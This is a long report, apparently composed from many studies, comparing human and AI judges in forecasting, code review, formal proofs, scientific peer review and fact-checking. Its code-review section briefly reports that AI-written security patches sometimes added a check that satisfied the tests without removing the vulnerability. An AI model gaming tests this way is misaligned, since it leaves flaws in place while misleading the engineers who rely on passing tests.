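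ForecastBench and Metaculus provide little evidence about long horizons or rare events. The questions in the Metaculus tournaments resolve within months. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, but differences between very small probabilities barely affect the Brier score. If events each have a 1% chance of happening, the expected score of a forecaster who says 3% is only 0.0004 worse than that of one who says 1%. It would take about 780 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and only about eight of the events would happen.

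### Which people to ask

Superforecasters might not help at all on questions about AI's own progress, because they and the AI systems have made the same mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI seems to have solved one in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If so, the 5% forecasts have a Brier score of 0.90.

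Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. These errors are not independent, because forecasters who expected progress to return to its slower earlier pace would have been wrong on many questions at once.

Experts don't always have this advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, in a tournament about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. A test that finds no cases where one group of people outperforms AI may therefore have used the wrong group, and anyone building a router for questions about AI should at least compare AI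 experts with superforecasters.

### Averaging human and AI forecasts

A router has to choose between the human and the AI answer, but probabilities can also be averaged. For an average with equal weights, the Brier score follows an exact formula:

score of the average = average of the two scores − ¼ × the average squared difference between the forecasts

Suppose the AI scores 0.10 over many questions and people score 0.12, where lower is better. Averaging their forecasts gives a score of 0.11 minus a quarter of the average squared difference between the forecasts. This beats the AI only if the average squared difference is more than 0.04, which means the forecasts are typically about 20 percentage points apart. Giving people a smaller weight lowers this requirement. With a very small weight, a typical difference of just over 14 points is enough, though the gain is also very small.

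Adding a less accurate forecaster to an average improves it when that forecaster is nearly as good as the better one and the two often disagree, because their errors partly cancel out. If people and AI make the same mistakes, as they did about AI progress, their forecasts will be close together and averaging will help little.

Adding much worse forecasters to a team can lower its score. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten. Some bot makers look for models that make different errors instead of just adding more forecasts. The highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament combined several models and included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

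Direct tests of combining human and AI forecasts are encouraging but old. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) found that showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still. The investment firm Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, yet combining its forecasts with those prices beat the prices alone. Both studies combined human forecasts with a fairly weak AI's, so they don't show whether people can still improve on the best systems of late 2026.

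Bridgewater's system also forecast events that had already happened, so its web searches could have revealed some answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, notes that Bridgewater's researchers found this leakage in 1.65% of search results. It describes their work as the most careful of its kind, but not rigorous enough to prove that the system matches superforecasters.

ForecastBench shows that an AI given the human forecast can still combine it poorly with its own. Its human and AI forecasters all saw a market price, which was ten days old when their forecasts were due. According to Dominus, submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and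 none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Many systems evidently moved too far from the price, much as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

### Managers who adjust demand forecasts

Companies have combined human and computer forecasts for decades. Software predicts how much of each product will sell, and a manager can change the number before the company orders stock. This case is useful because the company can record both forecasts and later compare them with actual demand.

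Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, managers' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help the most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Reductions were much more likely to help than increases, and managers raised forecasts they should have lowered more often than they made the opposite mistake.

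Private information is the likely explanation. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 units, but the manager has just learned that a shop chain that buys 300 will stop stocking the product, which past sales data could not show. The manager lowers the forecast to 700, actual sales are 720, and the error falls from 280 to 20. Another manager, who has no such news but feels optimistic, raises a forecast from 1,000 to 1,030. Actual sales are 980, so the error grows from 20 to 50. Managers usually need a definite reason to make a large reduction, but a small increase may reflect only optimism or pressure to meet a sales target.

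A company knows the size and direction of a manager's change to a forecast before the sales figures arrive, so it can use them in a rule. It could accept large reductions, ignore small changes and accept only half of each increase, which is the same as averaging the original and adjusted forecasts. Such a rule saves managers little time, because they have to propose a change before the company can classify it. A company could save time by asking managers to look only at products they have specific news about, such as a lost customer or a planned promotion.

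Later studies partly support this pattern, but the benefit varies. *Do Experts' Adjustments on Model-Based SKU-Level Forecasts Improve Forecast Quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) studied a pharmaceutical company and found that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and often worse. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) found the same difference between increases and reductions at a retailer that used AI forecasts. Large increases were common but tended to be inaccurate, while large reductions were rarer and usually better.

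*Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of giving a statistical model some of the managers' information. At one manufacturer, managers' adjustments to the basic forecast sometimes improved it during promotions, but a model that used data on past promotions had lower errors overall. Adding the managers' judgement to that model improved it somewhat, which suggests that they knew things about the coming promotions that the records of past ones did not contain.

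## Code review

Programmers who review code, like the managers who adjust sales forecasts, often know things that the records leave out. On most software projects, a programmer proposes a change to the code by submitting a pull request, which someone else reviews. On open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, the reviewers are usually maintainers, the people who run the project. They either merge the change into the shared code or ask for revisions.

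A reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws, checks that the change does what someone wanted, and judges whether it fits the project and will be easy to maintain. Automated tests help most with bugs, because running the code often reveals them. Whether a change is wanted or fits depends on what the people who use and maintain the project expect, which they may never have written down.

### CriticGPT and human reviewers

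In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to OpenAI's GPT-4, to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors also scored the reviews, without knowing who had written them.

The study used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, but only those that an earlier human rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were therefore harder than usual for AI to find, and ChatGPT's own mistakes were easier than usual for people to find.

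CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred AI reviews more than 80% of the time, and 63% of the time on the natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. They think some people could surely have beaten the models.

People raised far fewer false alarms than CriticGPT, including both invented bugs and trivial complaints. In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them, and they often deleted comments but rarely added any. The combined reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone. As in breast screening, people contributed mostly by removing false alarms.

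An AI reviewer that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating 28 reviews of each answer and varying how much it favored longer ones when choosing which to use. Suppose favoring longer reviews finds 10 more bugs per 100 programs but adds 50 false claims, and a programmer needs 10 minutes to dismiss each one. Each extra bug then takes 50 minutes of checking, which is worthwhile for a security flaw but not for a spelling mistake in an error message. The human-AI teams caught more bugs for a given number of false claims than the AI did at any of these settings.

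CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a person had rated flawless. When it flagged such an answer, a second person who saw its comments lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when people re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing comments. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and people may over-rely on confident criticism. The study used only short, standalone code, so the results don't show whether people or AI are better at judging how well a change fits a larger project.

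### What AI reviewers do now

Current AI reviewers can read a whole project and comment directly on pull requests, but programmers act on their comments much less often than on human ones. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. Tools that commented on a specific block of code led to changes more often than those that wrote one general comment on the whole change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions and 16.6% of those from AI agents. That study covered 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

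Adoption is a weak measure of whether a review comment is correct. A maintainer can refuse to merge a change until its author complies, but the author can usually ignore a bot. An AI comment can also be correct but not worth acting on. Still, the adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did, which gives maintainers a reason to be selective.

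The comments also differed in subject. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments were about defects or ways to improve the code. People covered these but also asked what the code was for, discussed how to test it and passed on knowledge about the project.

AI's record at finding bugs has improved greatly since CriticGPT. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes bugs Claude found in open-source libraries that had gone undetected for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of these bugs, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let some inputs overflow the program's memory.

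Logic bugs are harder to detect automatically because the software keeps running while breaking an unstated rule about how it should work. An online shop that pays the same refund twice has a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

AI agents still miss most bugs when they have to search a whole project without hints. *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (杨, 2026) describes a test that gave agents 100 real projects containing 4,100 past bugs, all of which a reader could have found from the code alone. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fixed 9.5% of them, at about $8 per bug. That figure understates how many it noticed, because an agent got credit only if its fix worked and its changes broke nothing else. Nobody gave the same task to people. The projects' own programmers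 had presumably missed these bugs at first, and may have found many of them only when the software failed.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the AI-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. Of the comments people wrote, 65% were ordinary review and 28% were instructions to the AI agent. Whether projects merge AI-written changes is no guide to their quality. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites some studies in which projects accepted AI changes less often than human ones, and another in which they accepted changes by Claude and OpenAI's Codex more often than human ones.

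*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% of programmers who used AI for review had it help them decide which parts of a change to concentrate on. This is a form of routing, but the survey did not measure whether it directed people to the right parts. Among programmers who dealt with AI comments on pull requests, 89% checked whether the comments were valid.

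### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

AI-written code is usually graded with human-written tests, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has checked what those tests miss. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

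METR (2026) then ran a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI has to fix problems that users reported. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they did not know which changes came from people.

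METR's published averages imply the figures for AI in this table.

| | AI changes that passed the tests | Human changes already merged |
|---|---|---|
| **Maintainers would merge** | about 38% | 68% |
| **Maintainers rated at least 80% finished** | about 57% | about 85% |

METR treats the 68% acceptance rate for human changes as the best score anyone could expect and divides the AI acceptance rate by it, which gives the headline result that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass. The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise, because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true human acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted share of acceptable AI changes could be from 47% to 69%.

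Maintainers who rejected a change chose from three main reasons: it was badly written or ignored the project's standards, it broke other code, or it didn't solve the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did better on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

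METR does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. A bigger limitation for comparing human and AI judges is that METR compared maintainers with automated tests, not with an AI reviewer. A language model asked to review the same changes might have raised many of the same objections. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI found that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution.

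### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is an attempt to automate the maintainer's decision. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026 and a harder version in October. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain the method, which the second version largely keeps. Maintainers choose tasks from their own projects and write down what a solution needs before they would merge it. Software then checks each solution in several ways:

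- **Function:** Tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else. A language model adapts some tests to harmless differences, such as a new function name.
- **The solution's own tests:** These must fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the problem is fixed doesn't detect it.
- **Scope:** Limits on size and location catch changes to unrelated code.
- **Quality:** A language model compares the change with the maintainer's written criteria for style and design.

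Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would insist on them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score for all the criteria it satisfies. To test the criteria, each maintainer tries to get a bad solution accepted and a good but unusual one rejected.

In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as these scores, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points on style. This version has 43% more blockers than the first, many of them about thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in similar code, a good solution fixes it in both places.

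FrontierCode suggests that a machine can apply much of a maintainer's judgement once the maintainer has turned it into written criteria for a particular task. Writing them took more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version. That effort makes sense for a benchmark that grades many models on the same tasks, but not for a pull request that someone could review in half an hour. It is still unclear whether an AI could write the criteria itself from a project's code and past reviews. Researchers could test this by having maintainers judge new solutions blind and comparing their decisions with those of an AI that wrote its own criteria.

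Careful checking also exposed weaknesses in ordinary human review. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's audits, by people and AI, often found unhandled cases in the merged code. In one project, an AI agent found a security flaw that the maintainers had let through.

### Which defects each side finds

None of the recent studies scored people and current AI reviewers on the same code changes against an independent reference answer, so the case for people or AI depends on the kind of defect.

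| Kind of problem | Who does better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Bugs in short programs** | AI | CriticGPT against contractors, 2024 |
| **Crashes and memory errors** | AI, probably | Claude's finds in long-used libraries, 2026 |
| **Logic bugs** | Unknown | AI finds some, but no human comparison |
| **Invented or trivial complaints** | People made fewer | CriticGPT study, 2024 |
| **Poor fit with the project** | People beat tests | METR, 2026, without an AI reviewer |
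| **A change nobody wanted** | People, probably | They know or can ask what users want |

Humans may also be better at spotting incomplete security fixes. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious and complicated vulnerabilities (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers sensibly recommend oversight by engineers who know the code, but they tested AI only as the author of the fixes. A second AI reviewing them might have caught the same faults.

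Like tumour types in breast screening, defect types are unknown until someone finds the defect, so a router can't use them to choose which changes to send to a person. It could use information available beforehand, such as whether a change affects payments or permissions, adds a feature that outside programmers will rely on, or touches a part of the project with few written rules. Projects can also divide the work by question instead of by case, with AI looking for bugs in every change and a maintainer deciding only whether the project wants the change.

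### Taste and unwritten requirements

Maintainers may reject AI changes partly because of personal taste. METR's data support this to some extent, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already accepted. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, but some of those rejections probably depended on which maintainer reviewed the change.

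What looks like a reviewer's preference often reflects a requirement that nobody wrote down. One FrontierCode task was to add a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines with the old method. The output on screen is the same, but the maintainer made this a blocker. If someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on screen.

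Maintainers' tastes make individual decisions noisy, but they don't easily explain the gap between human and AI changes, because the maintainers judged both without being told who wrote them. The gap is about 30 percentage points for changes that maintainers would merge, and still about 28 under the more lenient standard of changes they rated at least 80% finished. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have inflated the gap.

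It would help to separate requirements from preferences if two maintainers of the same project reviewed the same changes independently, because they should agree on requirements more often. METR had two maintainers for only one project, scikit-learn, and divided the changes between them, so its data can't be used to estimate how often they would have agreed. The dispute over who decides what counts as good work is harder to settle in scientific peer review, where reviewers don't have to maintain what they accept.

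### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can remove the need to review some properties of a program. Fuzzing, a common kind of testing, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, while a proof covers every allowed input. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

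Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into precise statements for Claude to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs at 239 entry points finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a modelled version of Linux and of one type of processor. OpenNET reports that they run to about 180 million lines. No one could read that much, but a program called Rocq can check every step.

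Reviewers no longer need to look for those errors in the code and conditions the proofs cover. But an image-decoding library could return the wrong picture every time without crashing, and the proof would still hold. Proving that code is correct requires a precise statement of what it should do. Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, but people had written that standard long before, and most pull requests have no such document.

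Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that people can write one specification for a whole class of tasks and let machines check every result. This works well for translating programs between languages, because every translation has to mean the same as its original. A pull request that adds a feature usually needs a new specification, and someone has to decide whether that specification describes what users want.

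Proofs also depend on software and definitions that they don't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing another version of zlib, one that had been proved correct in the language Lean. The fuzzing found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives an example of what people still have to review. Staff found no shortcuts in Claude's proofs about the company's VEIL system. But a mistake in the definitions that the proof checker takes as given had weakened one theorem, so a valid proof of it would have established less than the company's paper claimed. Claude had proved the stronger version anyway. The staff found most of the problems only after building a tool to help audit the work.

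## Peer review of scientific papers

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually asks a few researchers in the same field to read it and write a report. These peer reviews help the authors improve the paper and help an editor decide whether to publish it. Later events rarely show which review was right, so researchers who compare human and AI reviews have to choose someone to score them. Human reviewers can look much worse or somewhat better than AI, depending on who scores the reviews.

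### The Harvard comparison

The strongest result for AI comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. These reviews are much better than the ones most journals get. Specialists in each field choose the reviewers. The service pays reviewers well, tells them that good work may bring another paid assignment, and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality high or very high.

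*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) compares human reviews with reviews written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one version, Claude had only the paper under review and the instructions that the human reviewers received. In another, it had a prompt written for it and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

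GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, and its choice depended on the order of the reviews in the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors each compared ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which reviews came from AI, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs across the overall comparisons and all seven areas.

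By these scores, people do not outperform AI evaluators in any of the seven areas. The editors' result is less certain than GPT-5.5's because it is based on only 30 judgements, so the true share could be from about 70% to 95%. The uncertainty is greater if all three editors saw the same ten pairs.

### Objections to the judges

The computational biologist Heng Li objected to both AI systems and editors as judges of reviews in *Is AI review better than human review?*, a blog post of 31 October 2026. He argued that an AI judge may favour an AI review because AI systems think alike, and that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't really tell how scientifically deep a review is. EconoTimes reports that the three editors had not read the manuscripts.

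King and Worthington had already tested part of the first objection. They cite earlier evidence that AI models can prefer AI-written text, so they repeated the comparison after rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead, both in this test and among reviews of similar length. When GPT-5.5 also received the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

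These checks deal with style better than with substance. Suppose a paper's main result isn't new, and the human reviewer says so, but the AI reviewer and the AI judge both miss this. The AI review makes ten correct but smaller points, so the judge rates it above the human review, whose main criticism it treats as doubtful. Rewriting the human review in another style wouldn't change that. Shared mistakes favour the AI here, whereas they favour people when radiologists supply both the judgements and the reference answers.

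The results of a separate check of the reviews' accuracy are harder to explain as a matter of taste. A claim counted as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5%) for the AI reviews, compared with 152 of 956 (16%) for the human reviews. This is good evidence that the AI misread papers less often than the human reviewers did, although a correct claim can still be trivial.

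Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on further criticisms: a language model generated the areas for comparison, the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, and nearly all the papers were quantitative. The last criticism matters most for finding cases where human reviewers still do better. If the sample contained very few qualitative studies, the results can't rule out that people review them better, and an editor can recognise such studies at once. Erz nevertheless thinks language models are excellent reviewers and uses them on his own papers.

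### Scores from authors and editors

The largest test outside the laboratory took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that reviewed papers between August and November 2025. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

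The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their lead was largest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments on the AI reviews was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

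Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Resentment of human reviewers who recommended rejection may explain part of this, since the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, but not all of it, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Differences in who chose to respond may matter more. Authors sent in 2,500 responses about human reviews and only 575 about AI reviews, so the averages mostly compare different papers.

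Authors reached nearly the opposite verdict in *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (2026). Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi asked 109 authors to rate an AI review of their paper and the human reviews it had received through Review Commons, a preprint review service. The human reviews scored higher on five of seven qualities, including insight, detail and finding the most relevant gaps, and about the same on clarity and politeness. Two of the three researchers founded qed, the company behind the AI reviewer, so the result goes against their commercial interest. But each author compared one AI review with the combined comments of about three people, who together would probably notice more than any one of them. The authors also knew which review came from AI.

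King and Worthington also mention a study by Rajakumar and colleagues, who compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. They found that the human reviews raised more detailed and varied points.

A cardiology journal provides the clearest example of how the choice of measure can change the result, because the reviews stayed the same. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts (half accepted, half rejected) and had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini write 41 more. Two editors scored the quality of all the reviews without knowing who had written them. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI reviews scored significantly higher in six of seven areas according to the paper's table, or five according to its text.

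The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers compared the recommendations with the journal's final decisions. The AI agreed with the decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and the majority of human reviewers agreed on 23 of 32 (71.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours people, because it leaves out eight manuscripts on which the human reviewers were tied and because the journal had the human reviews when it made its decisions. The decisions are themselves an imperfect reference, since all 40 papers have now been published.

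Another study had expert scientists judge each comment in a review separately. Its results page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. An editor can't use this apparent small human advantage, because the top-rated reviewer can't be identified until the reviews have been scored.

| Who scored the reviews | AI reviewer | Result |
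|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** (King and Worthington) | Claude Opus 4.8 | AI preferred in 132 of 134 pairs |
| **Former editors** (King and Worthington) | Claude Opus 4.8 | AI preferred in 26 of 30 judgements |
| **Two editors** (Zancanaro and colleagues) | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | AI 13.2, people 11.4, out of 14 |
| **Authors and committee** (Biswas and colleagues) | AAAI-26 system | AI higher on 6 of 9 criteria |
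| **Expert scientists** (*CMU Paper Reviewer*) | GPT-5.2 | AI matched or beat the best person on 48.6% of papers |
| **Authors** (Lemberger and colleagues) | qed 1.0 | People higher on 5 of 7 qualities, level on 2 |

These studies differ in their AI systems and human reviewers as well as their scorers, and Claude Opus 4.8 may be a better reviewer than the first version of qed. It would be fairly easy to separate these explanations by asking authors who use rapidPeer to score both reviews of their own paper without knowing which is which. They know the paper better than any editor, and the service already surveys them.

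Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not rate AI reviews as better than human ones. That fits Lemberger and colleagues' survey but not the AAAI-26 survey, which he also cites. His point about workload is stronger. Journals normally require authors to answer every comment, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. AAAI-26 did not require authors to answer the AI reviews point by point, so their ratings may leave out much of the work of responding to a long review.

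### Finding errors

Researchers can avoid the problem of choosing a scorer by planting errors in papers and counting how many each reviewer finds. In October 2026, Brian and colleagues did this with clinical trials, as Li describes. Two other reports appear to cover the same experiment. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that GPT and Claude caught far more errors than people, and Гоменюк's *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

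Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but says the task has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. The objection is fair, because somebody already knew how to describe each planted error, while a reviewer may also need to notice that an experiment answers the wrong question. The error-spotting experiment is still the strongest evidence of an advantage for either side, because the right answers don't depend on anyone's opinion of a review.

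Biswas and colleagues also planted flaws, using an AI to insert 783 into papers from the previous year's conference. The AAAI-26 system found 64%, compared with 43% for a single request to a language model. It found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in a paper's significance. The stage of the system that looked specifically for problems with significance found 53% of them, so the final review left out some that the system had already found. Choosing what to mention seems to have been part of the difficulty. No people took this test, so it shows some of the system's weaknesses but can't show whether people would do better in those areas.

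It is less clear whether AI or human reviewers raise more false alarms. Respondents at AAAI-26 thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human reviews, but King and Worthington found about a third as many wrong claims in the AI reviews as in the human ones. Their Harvard study used a newer model and checked claims against the manuscripts, so it is probably the better guide to current systems.

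### Judging significance and deciding what to publish

The case for human reviewers is strongest on judging whether a paper matters, but most of the evidence is opinion. Among the AAAI-26 reviewers and senior committee members who responded, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. 47% agreed that it had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching. These answers suggest that people and AI notice different things, but they can't be used to calculate the opportunity or the risk of deferral because nobody checked whether the points were right or important. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

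Some AI reviewers have also been of little use to editors who can publish only a fraction of submissions, because they rarely recommend rejection. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compared recommendations on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology-related journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. In the cardiology study, however, 41% of AI reviews recommended rejection, compared with 36% of human ones, so an AI reviewer's leniency probably depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

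| Part of reviewing | Who does better | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding errors** | AI | Firm for planted errors, and AAAI-26 respondents agreed |
| **Coverage and detail** | AI, probably | Recent studies mostly favour AI, but Lemberger and colleagues and the *BMJ Open* study favour people |
| **Keeping minor points in proportion** | People, probably | Ratings at AAAI-26, with a system from 2025 |
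| **Novelty and significance** | People, possibly | Mostly written complaints, and King and Worthington's judge preferred AI on theory and ideas |
| **Recommending publication** | Neither, clearly | Similar agreement with decisions in cardiology, on 40 manuscripts |

A better test of significance would use an outcome that nobody knew at the time of review. Researchers could take papers from several years ago, ask people and AI which would prove important, and compare the answers with later replications and with how much other scientists built on the work. People would have to judge papers they didn't recognise, and the AI's training data would have to end before the papers appeared, which would rule out the newest models. Judging new papers and waiting for the outcomes would avoid these restrictions, but it would take years, and the models would be out of date by then.

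Turner would have an editor decide what to publish, with human reviewers the editor trusts, because a person should be accountable for what a field reads. That argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate, so it would still apply if AI became better at judging importance. An editor who accepts it can divide the work by question, as in code review, and ask human reviewers only whether the result is new and worth publishing. This takes less of their time than a full review, and the editor doesn't need to predict which papers the AI will misjudge.

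## Fact-checking the answers of a language model

Establishing whether one factual sentence is true is usually easier than establishing whether a scientific paper matters, so researchers can score fact-checkers more reliably than peer reviewers. Fact-checking has also produced the clearest success for routing so far. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that people recruited online were right more often than an AI on the sentences where the AI was least confident.

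### Sending 280 sentences to people

The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, someone asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check says that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference answer.

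The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that DeepMind had trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotes from the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotes support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

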